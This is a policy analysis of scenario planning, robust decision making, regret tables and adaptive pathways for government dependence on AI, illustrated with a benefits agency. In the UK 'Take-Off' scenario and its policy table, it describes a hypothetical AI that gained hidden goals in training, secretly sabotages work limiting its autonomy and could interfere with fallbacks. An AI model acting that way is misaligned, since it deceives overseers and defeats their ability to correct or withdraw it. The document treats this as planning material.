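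| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and organisations give AI limited access and autonomy. Many office workers manage several AI agents but check on them through the day. The benefits agency would probably still have most of its caseworkers, and suppliers would compete on price, so dependence of either kind would be modest. However, the jobs that disappear are the most junior ones, where future caseworkers would have learned the work.

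AI is equally limited in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best commercial ones, so an agency could easily change supplier. Outside the US and Europe, most countries have built on Chinese systems and depend on China for their infrastructure. Attackers are generally ahead of defenders, and rogue AI systems cause service outages. The agency would need its fallback more often than in Slow Burn, even though it would have more suppliers to choose from.

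Augmented Growth is the most optimistic of the five futures. AI can do most tasks a remote worker could, but humans stay involved in most of them, unemployment is stable, and wages rise. However, many workers' skills have declined. They "depend entirely on AI to perform their roles effectively" and struggle when it fails. In this future, the agency could keep all 500 caseworkers and still be unable to operate without the system.

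In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI has the same ability, but firms use it to replace people. Two American companies supply most users, and a country's political alignment can affect whether it keeps access to the most advanced systems. Entry-level hiring has collapsed in many sectors, experienced staff are leaving the workforce, and the people who approve AI's decisions overrule it less and less. Supplier dependence and functional dependence are both severe.

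In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything from 2029 onwards. The US controls who may use the best systems, and people approve recommendations they struggle to understand. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training. It runs critical services and secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. Withdrawal is difficult in all five futures because of what people have given up, but Take-Off is the only one in which the AI system also resists it.

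None of the six scores measures dependence. Augmented Growth scores only 2 for labour displacement, so an official who used that score to judge dependence would miss the lost skills. A better approach is to ask, for each scenario, who would do the task if the AI stopped and how long they would take to start.

The set also leaves out some combinations. In these scenarios, AI good enough to do a caseworker's job is always either fairly secure, as in the two middle scenarios, or far beyond human experts and out of control. A benefits agency might well end up with something in between, such as a system that decides claims well for three years until attackers learn to manipulate it. No scenario combines very capable AI with low adoption either, though the Government Office for Science acknowledges that legal, cultural and organisational barriers could produce this combination.

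### How the 2023 set fared

The office's list of changes between the two sets gives some idea of how well the first one lasted. The team reviewed the five original uncertainties, decided that they still captured the main unknowns, and made only small adjustments.

The scenarios at the low end of the range did less well. The 2026 team rewrote the 2023 scenario "AI Disappoints" as "Slow Burn" because it judged that AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if its highest capabilities took longer to arrive. It also lowered the capability score of "AI Wild West", now called "Open Frontier", from 3 to 1, so that the scenario represents a slowdown.

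Rapid progress in AI explains this shift. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that leading models could complete software tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, succeeding about half the time. Task length therefore doubled roughly every three months, although the office elsewhere gives the usual rate as one doubling every seven months. At that slower rate, the models would have reached about 40 minutes by February 2026.

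Other revisions corrected faults in the original set. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" combined heavy job losses with an adoption score of only 3. Its successor, Transformation Economy, scores 5, because many firms would have to adopt AI before so many jobs could disappear. The team also merged two of the five original futures because they overlapped despite the experts' vote for diversity. It filled the empty place with Augmented Growth, partly to balance the risks with more opportunities.

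This list of revisions is not a test of the scenarios, because the office did not record in 2023 what each future implied for 2025 and then compare it with what happened. Readers can't make the comparison from the scores either, because each scale is relative to what was plausible when the team drew it up. An agency that writes its own scenarios could avoid this problem by adding two or three measurable statements, with dates, to each one. It should also publish them promptly, since the 2023 set did not appear until April 2025.

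### Whether the slowest scenario is still slow

By December 2026, AI had already surpassed part of what the Slow Burn scenario describes for 2030, when AI supports scientific discovery but has trouble producing novel insights. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a mathematician who had worked on the conjecture for years said the proof used a completely new construction. In the UK scenarios, AI far outperforms experts in mathematics only on the middle course for capability or a higher one.

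Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Slow Burn fits open-ended work better. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to see whether they could replace its staff. Its answer was "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Low adoption also remains plausible, since only about a quarter of UK firms were using AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms used it.

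The agency could therefore keep Slow Burn as a future in which organisations are slow to trust AI, but it should assume more capable AI than the scenario describes. This would also add the missing combination of high capability and low adoption. The claim that progress slows after 2028 is harder to judge. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that period ends in November 2027, before the predicted slowdown.

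### Other ways to design the futures

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses more uncertainties and defines them more tightly. The team listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten typical futures.

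Definitions like these let two readers agree on whether something has happened, which is harder with a score of 3 out of 5. They also create sharp cutoffs, so a speed-up of 2.9 times counts as "no" and one of 3 times as "yes", though an official would hardly notice the difference.

Deciding which futures to discard also takes judgment, and two careful teams can disagree. CFG ruled out an all-out AI race between the US and China unless AI had already begun to automate its own development. Open Frontier comes close to the combination CFG ruled out, with slow AI progress, rival American and Chinese spheres of influence and escalating cyberwarfare. CFG also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models do not lead to large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought these futures unlikely. The number of its futures that go badly therefore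 reflects what the team found important rather than how likely bad outcomes are.

A bigger drawback for an official concerned with dependence is that the nine questions leave out rapid uptake and job losses, which CFG treated as consequences of other factors. That makes sense when studying the race between AI developers, but a benefits agency would have to add both back.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes four trajectories to 2030 that differ only in pace: AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These help an official who only needs to consider how capable AI might become, for instance to estimate how long a technical standard will last. They are less useful for deciding how many suppliers to have, because equally capable AI could come from two companies or from twenty.

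*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells one detailed story. A fictional American company automates programming and then AI research, while China tries to catch up. The story has two endings. In one, the company races on and loses control of its AI, and in the other it slows down and people keep control.

A single story is useful for showing how one event could lead to another and what to watch. CFG took early ideas about which factors to track, including the supply of computing power, from an earlier story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. But detail makes a story more convincing while making it less likely to come true exactly as written. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all ten happening is about 11%. The benefits agency could use such a story to rehearse one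 emergency, but it would need to consider other futures before choosing how many staff to keep.

### Whether to attach probabilities

The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. It regards the future of AI as a matter of deep uncertainty, which calculating probabilities cannot resolve. The scenarios also overlap, and the real future will combine parts of several, so their probabilities need not add up to 100% and it is unclear what would count as one scenario coming true.

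Forecasters reply that people act on probabilities whether or not they write them down. If nobody supplies any, readers can choose the future they like or treat all five as equally likely. The agency also needs probabilities to decide how much to spend. In the earlier example, extra caseworkers were worth their cost if the chance of suddenly losing the system was above about 3% a year. The agency can't learn whether that chance is 1% or 10% from a set of scenarios that merely includes such a loss.

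Readers given a set of scenarios without probabilities may use only some of them. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to test its own plans, but used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It treated advanced AI as a baseline, reasoning that health services needed to work out how to deploy and govern AI and capture its value. The department chose scenarios that would put pressure on the system, not simply the ones it liked. But leaving out both slow futures has much the same effect as giving them a probability of zero. A department that did this could not test what would happen if it cut staff in expectation of AI that arrived late.

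The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because forecasters can assign probabilities to precise questions instead of whole scenarios. A forecaster can estimate the chance that two companies will supply more than 80% of the government's AI by the end of 2030, even though nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of "Transformation Economy". In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed using scenarios to suggest which questions to ask, then having forecasters estimate the answers and revise them as evidence arrives.

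This works best for questions that resolve within a few years, because forecasters can then learn from their mistakes. It helps less with questions like whether a whole society could relearn a skill after twenty years. But as in the earlier choice between waiting and adopting, officials may not need to agree on the exact probability.

### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Tetlock had earlier found that scenarios can make forecasts worse. In experiments he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), people estimated the chances of various futures for Japan and for Canada, including the secession of Quebec. They then worked through detailed accounts of how each future might come about, and estimated the chances again.

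The exercise raised their estimates for many of the futures, because a story makes its outcome easier to imagine. People who raised one probability did not lower the others to match, so their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest in the open-minded thinkers whom Tetlock calls "foxes", who were usually the better forecasters. Most of the dramatic changes in the stories did not happen, so taking them more seriously did not improve the forecasts.

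The experiments are good evidence against using a scenario workshop to estimate probabilities. An agency that wants probabilities should collect estimates before and after the workshop, and make those for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%. The experiments are weaker evidence against scenarios themselves, which are meant to improve decisions. A planner might overestimate the chance of losing a supplier and still be right to prepare for it.

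*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice, Sheffi and Singh, 2015) reports field experiments in which transport specialists judged long-lived investments before and after using scenarios. After working with one scenario, the specialists tended to favour an investment more if it would be useful in that future, and less if it would not. Using several scenarios made them more inclined to choose flexible options, but did not reliably make them less confident in their judgments, which advocates of the method had hoped it would.

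A shift towards flexibility is encouraging for an agency worried about lock-in. It also means that whoever chooses the scenarios has considerable influence over the decision, particularly if officials see only one scenario. The experiments measured specialists' preferences but could not show whether those preferences led to better results, which would take decades to appear for a road or a port. Nobody has yet published a comparable experiment on decisions about AI, so the case for using scenarios there is based on reasoning and on these results from other fields.

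### Faults to look for

The easiest fault to recognise is a set of futures that differ in only one respect. If the benefits agency imagined cheap, moderately priced and expensive AI, it would learn something about its budget, but in all three futures the system would work, the courts would allow it and former caseworkers would be available to hire. The price might matter much less than a court ruling against the system in a year when there were no former caseworkers to hire. The agency needs a second and third uncertainty that would change what it does, rather than more prices.

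When three futures sit on a single scale, people are also tempted to plan for the middle one, which turns the exercise back into a single forecast. The UK set partly avoids this by having two futures with middling AI, one prosperous and one painful. Augmented Growth could still become the comfortable choice, since it scores highest for security and cooperation and is described as continued progress, which makes it sound like the normal course of events. A team can guard against this by asking what would go wrong in its favourite future. The description of Augmented Growth already includes an answer, since its workers struggle when their systems fail.

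The hardest fault to notice is leaving out the planner's own influence. The Government Office for Science assumes no policy intervention by the UK government, so that departments can test any policy against the same background. This is sensible, but it can make the futures seem outside the government's control. If a government tells every agency to use the same supplier and stops hiring junior staff, it helps to create the concentrated market and collapsed recruitment of the Transformation Economy scenario. The office's guidance addresses this by having planners consider whether a proposal makes some scenarios more likely. It also recommends backcasting, in which planners describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

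A single agency has little influence over the world market for AI, but a great deal over its own dependence. Its scenarios should therefore cover what it cannot control, such as whether anyone else is still training caseworkers. The number of caseworkers it keeps is its own decision and belongs in the policies it tests. A scenario that begins with only 100 caseworkers left in 2030 wrongly treats that decision as an outside event.

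## Choosing policies that hold up across the futures

Once the benefits agency has a set of scenarios, it has to choose between policies that do very well in some futures and policies that do fairly well in all of them. A robust policy does acceptably across many futures, though it may be best in none. The best-known method for finding robust policies is Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND.

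### Robust Decision Making step by step

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts robust decision making (RDM) with analysis that uses models to describe a single best-estimate future. RDM starts with proposed policies and uses models to find the futures in which each policy fails. People who disagree about which future is likely can therefore work on the same analysis.

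Planners begin by stating their aims, their options and what they cannot control. Suppose the benefits agency wants to know whether 200 caseworkers would be enough if its AI system stopped without warning. It aims never to have more than 300,000 undecided claims, three months' work for the old staff of 500. It doesn't know how long an outage would last or how much skill its caseworkers will have lost by then.

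The planners then test each option against many futures. The agency could try outages of 1 to 12 months, with caseworkers deciding claims at 50% to 100% of their old pace in steps of ten percentage points, which makes 72 combinations. If the agency recruits nobody during the outage, 200 caseworkers meet the aim in 23 of these combinations.

Next, the planners look for what the failures have in common. The agency's plan survives every outage of up to three months and fails in every outage of six months or more. Staff skill affects the result only for outages of four or five months. With two unknowns, the planners can see this pattern in a spreadsheet, but studies with dozens of unknowns use algorithms that search the results for a simple description of the failures.

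Finally, the planners revise the option and test it again. Suppose the agency adds the fixed rules from the earlier example, with the rules deciding 30,000 claims a month and each caseworker deciding up to 150 harder ones. The plan now meets the aim in 35 combinations and survives every outage of up to five months. The agency can keep revising until it has an acceptable plan or knows which failures it is accepting.

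A result of 35 out of 72 isn't a probability, because it depends on which outages the agency chose to test. If the agency had also tried outages of 13 to 24 months, the same plan would have succeeded in 35 cases out of 144. The useful finding is the length of outage at which the plan fails, which the agency can compare with what it knows about suppliers and courts. Lempert (2025) calls this alternation between calculation and discussion "deliberation with analysis" in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

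### The Colorado River

One of the largest completed applications concerns the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people in the south-western United States. The US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river began a study of its next 50 years in 2010 and published it in 2012. Analysts ran a model of the river and its 12 main reservoirs through 23,508 futures. The futures combined river flows from historical records, ancient climates and climate models with six levels of demand and two ways of operating the system.

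One aim was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, at least 1,000 feet above sea level. The analysts found that existing management would probably fail if the river's long-term average flow fell below about 18.5 billion cubic metres a year and an eight-year drought brought the average below 16 billion. The historical record already included such conditions.

They then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, reuse of waste water and desalination. In futures with a declining water supply, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures protected it less well but cost no more than $5.25 billion. A follow-up analysis found that carrying on as before did badly in dry futures, and building everything at once did badly in wet ones because it wasted much of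 the money. Policies that added measures as conditions worsened did reasonably well in both, but no policy did well in every future.

The river has since been in serious trouble. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) acknowledges that two decades of measures were not robust enough to stop the reservoirs' decline. Xinhua's *U.S. proposes final review on Lake Powell, Lake Mead reservoirs* (2026) reports that the two lakes together hold less water than at any time since Lake Powell began filling in 1963. The decline is weak evidence against RDM, because the main operating rules dated from 2007, before the study, and the study had identified the danger. Although the states knew the danger, they had reached no long-term settlement after four years of talks about new rules. In August 2026 the Interior Department (2026)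 adopted its own ten-year framework, which allows the government to cut deliveries to Arizona, California and Nevada by up to 40%.

The Bureau of Reclamation used the same family of methods to prepare that framework. It explains that it assigned no probabilities to future river flows because scientists do not agree on how to estimate them. It also warned that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs. A search for a robust policy can therefore show that none of the available options is robust, and an agency that learns this early has more time to look for others.

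### A regret table for the benefits agency

Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved there. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares 100 policies under 100 versions of a climate model and ranks them by regret. It frames the idea as two questions, "what happens if we are wrong?" and "how much better could we have done?" The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret.

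Suppose the benefits agency has not yet automated and is considering three policies. It could automate every claim and keep no fallback. It could hold off, keeping all 500 caseworkers and giving them AI only as an aid. Or it could adopt the system in stages and keep a tested fallback. The table gives invented payoffs, in millions of dollars relative to using no AI, with regret in brackets.

| Policy | Slow AI progress | Continued progress | Very rapid progress | Largest regret |
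|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation without fallback | 40 (0) | 70 (0) | −80 (100) | 100 |
| Holding off | 10 (30) | 5 (65) | 20 (0) | 65 |
| Staged adoption with a fallback | 30 (10) | 55 (15) | 10 (10) | 15 |

Full automation is the best policy if progress is slow or continues at its present pace. If progress is very rapid, the system changes faster than anyone can check it, and the agency has nobody to take over the work when the system has to be withdrawn. Full automation is then worth −80 and holding off is worth 20, so the regret of full automation is 20 − (−80) = 100. Staged adoption is not the best policy in any of the three futures, but its regret is never more than 15, so Savage's rule selects it.

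The result depends on the fallback working. If the fallback existed only on paper, staged adoption might do nearly as badly as full automation when progress is very rapid. If its payoff in that future fell below −45, its largest regret would exceed 65, and the rule would select holding off.

### How likely very rapid progress must be

The regret table contains no probabilities, but the agency can work out which probabilities would change its choice. Let p be the chance of very rapid progress, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The expected values are then

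Full automation: 55(1 − p) − 80p = 55 − 135p

Staged adoption: 42.5(1 − p) + 10p = 42.5 − 32.5p

The two are equal when p is 12.5/102.5, or about 12%. Above that, staged adoption is worth more, and holding off is better still only when p exceeds about 78%. An official who puts the chance of very rapid progress at 15% and one who puts it at 60% can therefore agree on staged adoption without resolving their disagreement.

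An official who puts the chance of very rapid progress at 5% should prefer full automation, which then has an expected value about 7 higher than staged adoption. Minimax regret doesn't depend on probabilities, so it favors staged adoption whether that chance is 50% or 1%. At 1%, the agency would give up about 11 in expected value to protect itself against very rapid progress.

If the agency deletes very rapid progress from the list, full automation has no regret in either remaining future, so the rule selects it. Planners can therefore reverse the decision by including a future they consider barely worth listing, or by leaving out one they find embarrassing to discuss. This is a serious weakness in a rule that people adopt because they don't trust their own probabilities.

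For this agency, the 12% threshold is probably more useful than the rule itself, because it gives officials a specific probability to debate. Those who want full automation have to argue that the chance of very rapid progress is below about 12%, and forecasters can help judge whether that is reasonable. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold and nobody can narrow them, the regret table is a good reason to choose staged adoption, whose regret is at most 15.

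Planners can also combine the two approaches. The climate study of 100 model versions averages over uncertain numbers within each version, where probabilities are available, and uses regret only to compare versions that scientists can't rank by likelihood. The agency could likewise use past records to predict the number of claims and use regret to handle uncertainty about the pace of AI.

### Objections to choosing by robustness

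The most common objection is that the list of futures is arbitrary, as the deleted column shows. A commenter raised this problem on *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, an online introduction to these methods, and the author replied that experts can write the scenarios, as they do for climate change, and that the people affected can help to choose them. This makes it harder for one official to rig the list, although the members of a group can still all overlook the same future.

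RDM's main answer is to use far more futures and then look for ones that would overturn the conclusion. An early RDM study of climate policy compared carbon taxes with a combination of taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures, and the combination was preferable in most of them. A computer search for further futures that would contradict this result found none. But such a search covers only what the model can represent. If a model of the benefits agency assumed that caseworkers were always available to hire, the search would never find the future in which they are not. Expected value has the same problem, since leaving a future out is equivalent to giving it a probability of zero.

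Minimax regret has another defect that expected value lacks, which is that adding an option the agency rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the agency considers hiring 300 extra caseworkers so that it can take over claims from other agencies if their systems fail. This would be worth 120 if progress is very rapid and would lose 50 otherwise. Its largest regret is 120, so the rule rejects it. But it raises the best possible result under very rapid progress from 20 to 120, which raises the largest regret of staged adoption to 110 and that of holding off to only 100, so the agency would now hold off. An absolute standard, such as never having more than 300,000 undecided claims, avoids this problem because adding an option doesn't affect whether another one meets the standard.

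Critics also object that robust policies are compromises that give up too much. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, finds that choosing the policy with the best worst case is often too conservative. If holding off were worth 12 in the slow and continued futures, for instance, that rule would select it over staged adoption, whose worst result is 10. The agency would forgo 43 under continued progress to improve its worst case by 2. Minimax regret is less cautious because it counts missed gains as well as losses. Even so, an agency that chooses staged adoption gives up 10 or 15 whenever very rapid progress does not arrive. If it never needs the fallback, it will have trouble justifying that loss to a finance ministry.

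Whole numbers in a table may also look more certain than they are, so the agency should check how wrong they can be before the choice changes. The payoff of −80 is the most speculative figure in the table, but minimax regret would select staged adoption as long as that payoff was below 5. The 12% threshold is less stable. It would be 20% if full automation lost 40 under very rapid progress and about 7% if it lost 160, so the agency should report the threshold as a range.

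Reasonable rules for choosing a policy can give different answers. Choosing the policy that is best in the most futures would favour full automation, which is best in two of the three. The climate review concludes that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique answer. Advocates of RDM accept this because they want the analysis to show people the trade-offs and leave the choice to them. However, officials may look at the results and then pick the rule that favours the policy they already wanted. They can reduce this risk by choosing the rule before anyone runs the analysis. Researchers have also rarely evaluated whether organisations that use RDM make better decisions than those that don't, so the case for it still rests largely on argument.

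### What researchers have done for AI policy

By late 2026, many organisations had discussed how AI policies might fare in several possible futures, but very few had published calculations. The Government Office for Science says that departments across the UK government have used its earlier scenarios to stress-test their policies. There is much less public information about which policies failed and what the departments changed. The health department's work, described earlier, covered only three of the five futures.

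Other exercises have also relied on discussion. Girven describes a RAND programme that ran crisis games about very advanced AI 52 times, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Such games can show that officials lack a plan or the authority to carry it out, but they don't compare the results of several policies in the same future. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports on workshops that looked for employment policies suited to both a slower and a faster future and had participants vote on them. The votes show which ideas participants found promising, which is weaker evidence than a test of how the policies would perform.

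A single detailed story can still expose a policy's weakness. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives the example of a law making AI developers strictly liable for harm. In a story where companies race ahead and lose control of their systems, the law might prevent some risky releases early on but does little later, because liability needs courts that can still make a company pay. According to the article, someone more worried about criminals misusing AI could reasonably reject that story and keep the law. Testing the law against the story would then at least show which future its supporters have in mind.

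The closest thing to a full RDM study of AI policy is *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), by an economist at RAND. Sytsma simulated 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of futures. The model separates "horizontal" automation, in which machines take over new tasks from people, from "vertical" automation, which improves tasks that machines already do. The futures varied in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far tasks depend on one another. Sytsma measured each package's effect on income growth and inequality, its regret, and how often it achieved the desired outcome.

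All the best packages strongly encouraged vertical automation, whatever the aim. Sytsma suggests adding moderate limits on horizontal automation if the government wants to keep growth at or above its historical rate while managing inequality. Packages that produced transformative growth worked in a much narrower range of conditions. The study shows that RDM can produce specific advice about AI, but its measures of success do not include whether anyone could withdraw the technology. Improving a system that already decides every claim might raise productivity and also make the system harder to give up. A version for officials worried about dependence would also need to measure how long withdrawal would take.

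*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies minimax regret to the separate question of how much computing power to commit to safety research. It compares fixed shares across 13 versions of the technology. Nine change one feature of the baseline, such as how productive safety work is, and three combine several unfavourable changes. The study measures regret in percentage points of the probability of catastrophe. Its baseline assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. Many experts would dispute that figure, and it affects the conclusions more than the choice of rule does.

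In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) prove that a regulator who doesn't know how a firm learns or what it wants gets the best worst-case guarantee by limiting how fast the firm may scale up a technology and adjusting that limit as evidence arrives. The proof applies to their model of a regulator and a firm, and doesn't determine what the limit should be for a real AI system.

Much of the remaining literature recommends robust policies without testing any. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to favour investments that are valuable across scenarios, and warns that many preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, argues that governments should start to act on jobs before they know whether AI will destroy, reshape or create them. *Rebooting AI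 Governance* proposes applying RDM's family of methods to AI governance. These suggestions are sensible, but they don't show officials which investments would hold up across scenarios.

### Three policies tested on the UK scenarios

An official without a suitable model can still test a policy by judgement. The table shows this kind of test for three kinds of policy that governments already use, across the five futures in the UK set. Exit requirements oblige organisations to have a tested plan to stop using an AI system. Investment in domestic capacity pays for a country's own models and data centres. Limits on automated decisions require a person to make certain decisions, as the EU's data protection law already does for some decisions with legal effects.

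| Scenario | Exit requirements | Domestic AI capacity | Limits on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Cheap but seldom needed | Poor value while suppliers compete on price | Cheap, and leave junior staff work to learn from |
| Open Frontier | Useful in frequent outages | Useful for running open models, wasteful for training new ones | Useful when attackers manipulate a system |
| Augmented Growth | Fail if they cover only suppliers, because staff have lost skill | Poor value while countries cooperate | Fail if the person deciding relies on AI |
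| Transformation Economy | Most valuable, but too late once staff have left | Most valuable, though domestic models may lag behind | Costly, and approval tends to become automatic |
| Take-Off | Work only if the leading AI system cannot interfere with the fallback | May keep basic services independent | Fail if people cannot understand what they approve |

Exit requirements do best overall. In Slow Burn, where organisations still have most of their staff, the regret is little more than the cost of the tests. Most current rules cover only leaving a supplier, so they would fail in Augmented Growth. To fix this, the rules should require each organisation to show every year that it can do a minimum amount of work without any AI model. They also have to take effect before experienced staff leave, which may be soon in a country that is trying to automate quickly. The UK government's *Interim government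 response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), for example, aims to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7.

Domestic capacity has the largest possible regret of the three if it means training a national model to rival the best. A government would have to spend most of the money before it knew whether it would lose access to foreign models, and it would probably keep that access in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth. A smaller programme could pay for data centres and for engineers who can run downloadable models and move public services between them. That would be useful in Open Frontier and provide a fallback in the Transformation Economy, though neither the large programme nor the small one reduces functional dependence.

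Limits on automated decisions are the hardest to judge because their economic cost rises with the quality of the AI. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* estimates that annual growth would be 3.8 percentage points higher if the economy embraced AI agents than if it used AI only as a tool. The estimate assumes that developers solve the safety problems, and it covers the whole economy, so it greatly overstates the cost of having people decide who loses a benefit. But it shows why there would be pressure to loosen a broad limit wherever AI is very capable.

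A limit that only requires a person's approval fails in three of the five futures, because an overseer without skill is not a fallback. The limit could instead reserve for caseworkers any refusal that could cause someone to lose their home, as well as the random sample of claims, suggested earlier, that they decide without seeing the AI's answer. This would cost more in salaries than requiring a signature on every decision, but it would also help the agency meet the stricter exit requirement, so the two policies are worth more together than separately.

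The revised policies would still be weakest in Take-Off, where the leading system works against attempts to limit it. A fallback with separate computers and practised staff might let the agency keep providing benefits, but the agency would have to create it before AI took off.

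## Setting the conditions for changing course

Staged adoption had the smallest regret of the three policies that the benefits agency compared, but the agency still has to decide when to move to the next stage and when to go back. It can set triggers in advance, which are measured conditions that lead to a change of policy. Without them, officials have to argue about what counts as trouble while it is growing.

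### Adaptive policy pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to make plans that can change. Planners choose a first action and work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting its aim, called its adaptation tipping point. They list the actions that would still be available then, find the tipping point of each, and repeat this until the plan covers the whole period. The result resembles a metro map, in which each action is a line and each tipping point is a station where planners have to change lines. Planners also choose what to measure so that they can see a tipping point approaching early enough to change actions.

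A tipping point is a condition, and when it is reached depends on which future arrives. Suppose an agency uses AI to decide simple renewals, and its 300 caseworkers can decide up to 60,000 other claims a month. This arrangement stops working when more claims than that need a caseworker. That might happen in 2027 if there is a recession and in 2032 if there isn't. The agency doesn't have to predict the year as long as it counts the claims that need a caseworker each month.

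At that point, the agency could hire more caseworkers or let the AI decide more types of claim. Extending the AI is faster, but if the agency then lets caseworkers go, it can't return to the earlier arrangement until it has trained replacements. The map should therefore show which actions close off others, and for how long. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, note that tipping points can also be opportunities. One might come when an open-weight model becomes good enough for the benefits agency to run on its own machines.

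### London's flood defences

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan of this kind for the Thames in 2012. Walls, embankments and gates protect 1.42 million people along the estuary. The largest structure is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that the agency closes when it forecasts a tide too high for the walls upstream. The sea is rising, but nobody knows how fast it will rise this century.

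*An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the plan's thresholds. One is an average of 50 barrier closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance and make the gates less reliable. Before closures reach that limit, the owners of the upstream walls must raise them by half a metre so that higher tides can pass without a closure. The Environment Agency must also have improved or replaced the barrier before the chance of water reaching 6.5 metres there exceeds 0.1% in any year.

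The work has to be finished before the water reaches the threshold, so the Environment Agency counts back from the date it expects that to happen. According to *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the agency expects the present barrier to stop giving enough protection in 2070. Design and construction take so long that it must choose among seven options by 2040. To keep the choice open until then, it needs, among other things, rights to land for all seven.

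The Environment Agency checks indicators such as sea level and barrier closures every five years and updates its plan for the Thames estuary every ten. If the sea rises faster than expected, the deadlines for raising the walls become earlier, but the planned heights stay the same. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reported that the sea at Southend, at the mouth of the estuary, had risen by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911. The first full update, in 2023, moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050.

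The Environment Agency also moved the deadline for choosing a barrier from 2050 to 2040, although the barrier must still be ready by 2070. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the earlier date leaves enough time for planning and approval. For the walls downstream, the agency raised the planning time from 5 years to between 10 and 15. These changes came from a better estimate of how long the response would take. An organisation that watches only the threat can easily forget to review that estimate.

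Even the new dates may be too late. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates were closing more often than anticipated. A new barrier could take 30 years to build. If both figures are right, the decision would need to be made between 2020 and 2030 instead of in 2040. Closures averaged about five a year in the barrier's first four decades, but the report forecast 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

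The published plan still gives the dates 2040 and 2070. In *Before the flood*, one expert is fairly confident that the barrier can last until 2050 or 2060 if the Environment Agency stops closing it for river floods, forecasts tides more accurately and eventually raises the walls. Another, Cloke, criticises the plan's "wait-and-see attitude" and points out that the present barrier opened 31 years after the flood that prompted it. The Environment Agency has promised to reappraise the options before its 2030 review, which, on the officials' dates, is the last at which it could choose a new barrier in time.

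### Where to put a trigger

The Thames plan subtracts the years needed for construction from a deadline. When a harm grows by doubling, a similar calculation gives the level at which to act. Let U be the unacceptable level, d the time the harm takes to double, r the time the response takes, and m the delay before a change shows up in the figures. The trigger is

T = U × 2^(−(r + m)/d)

If the harm doubles every six months and the response takes 12 months, the harm will double twice before the response is complete, so the trigger must be set at one quarter of the unacceptable level. If the figures are also three months old, the harm will go through two and a half doublings, and the trigger falls to about 18% of that level.

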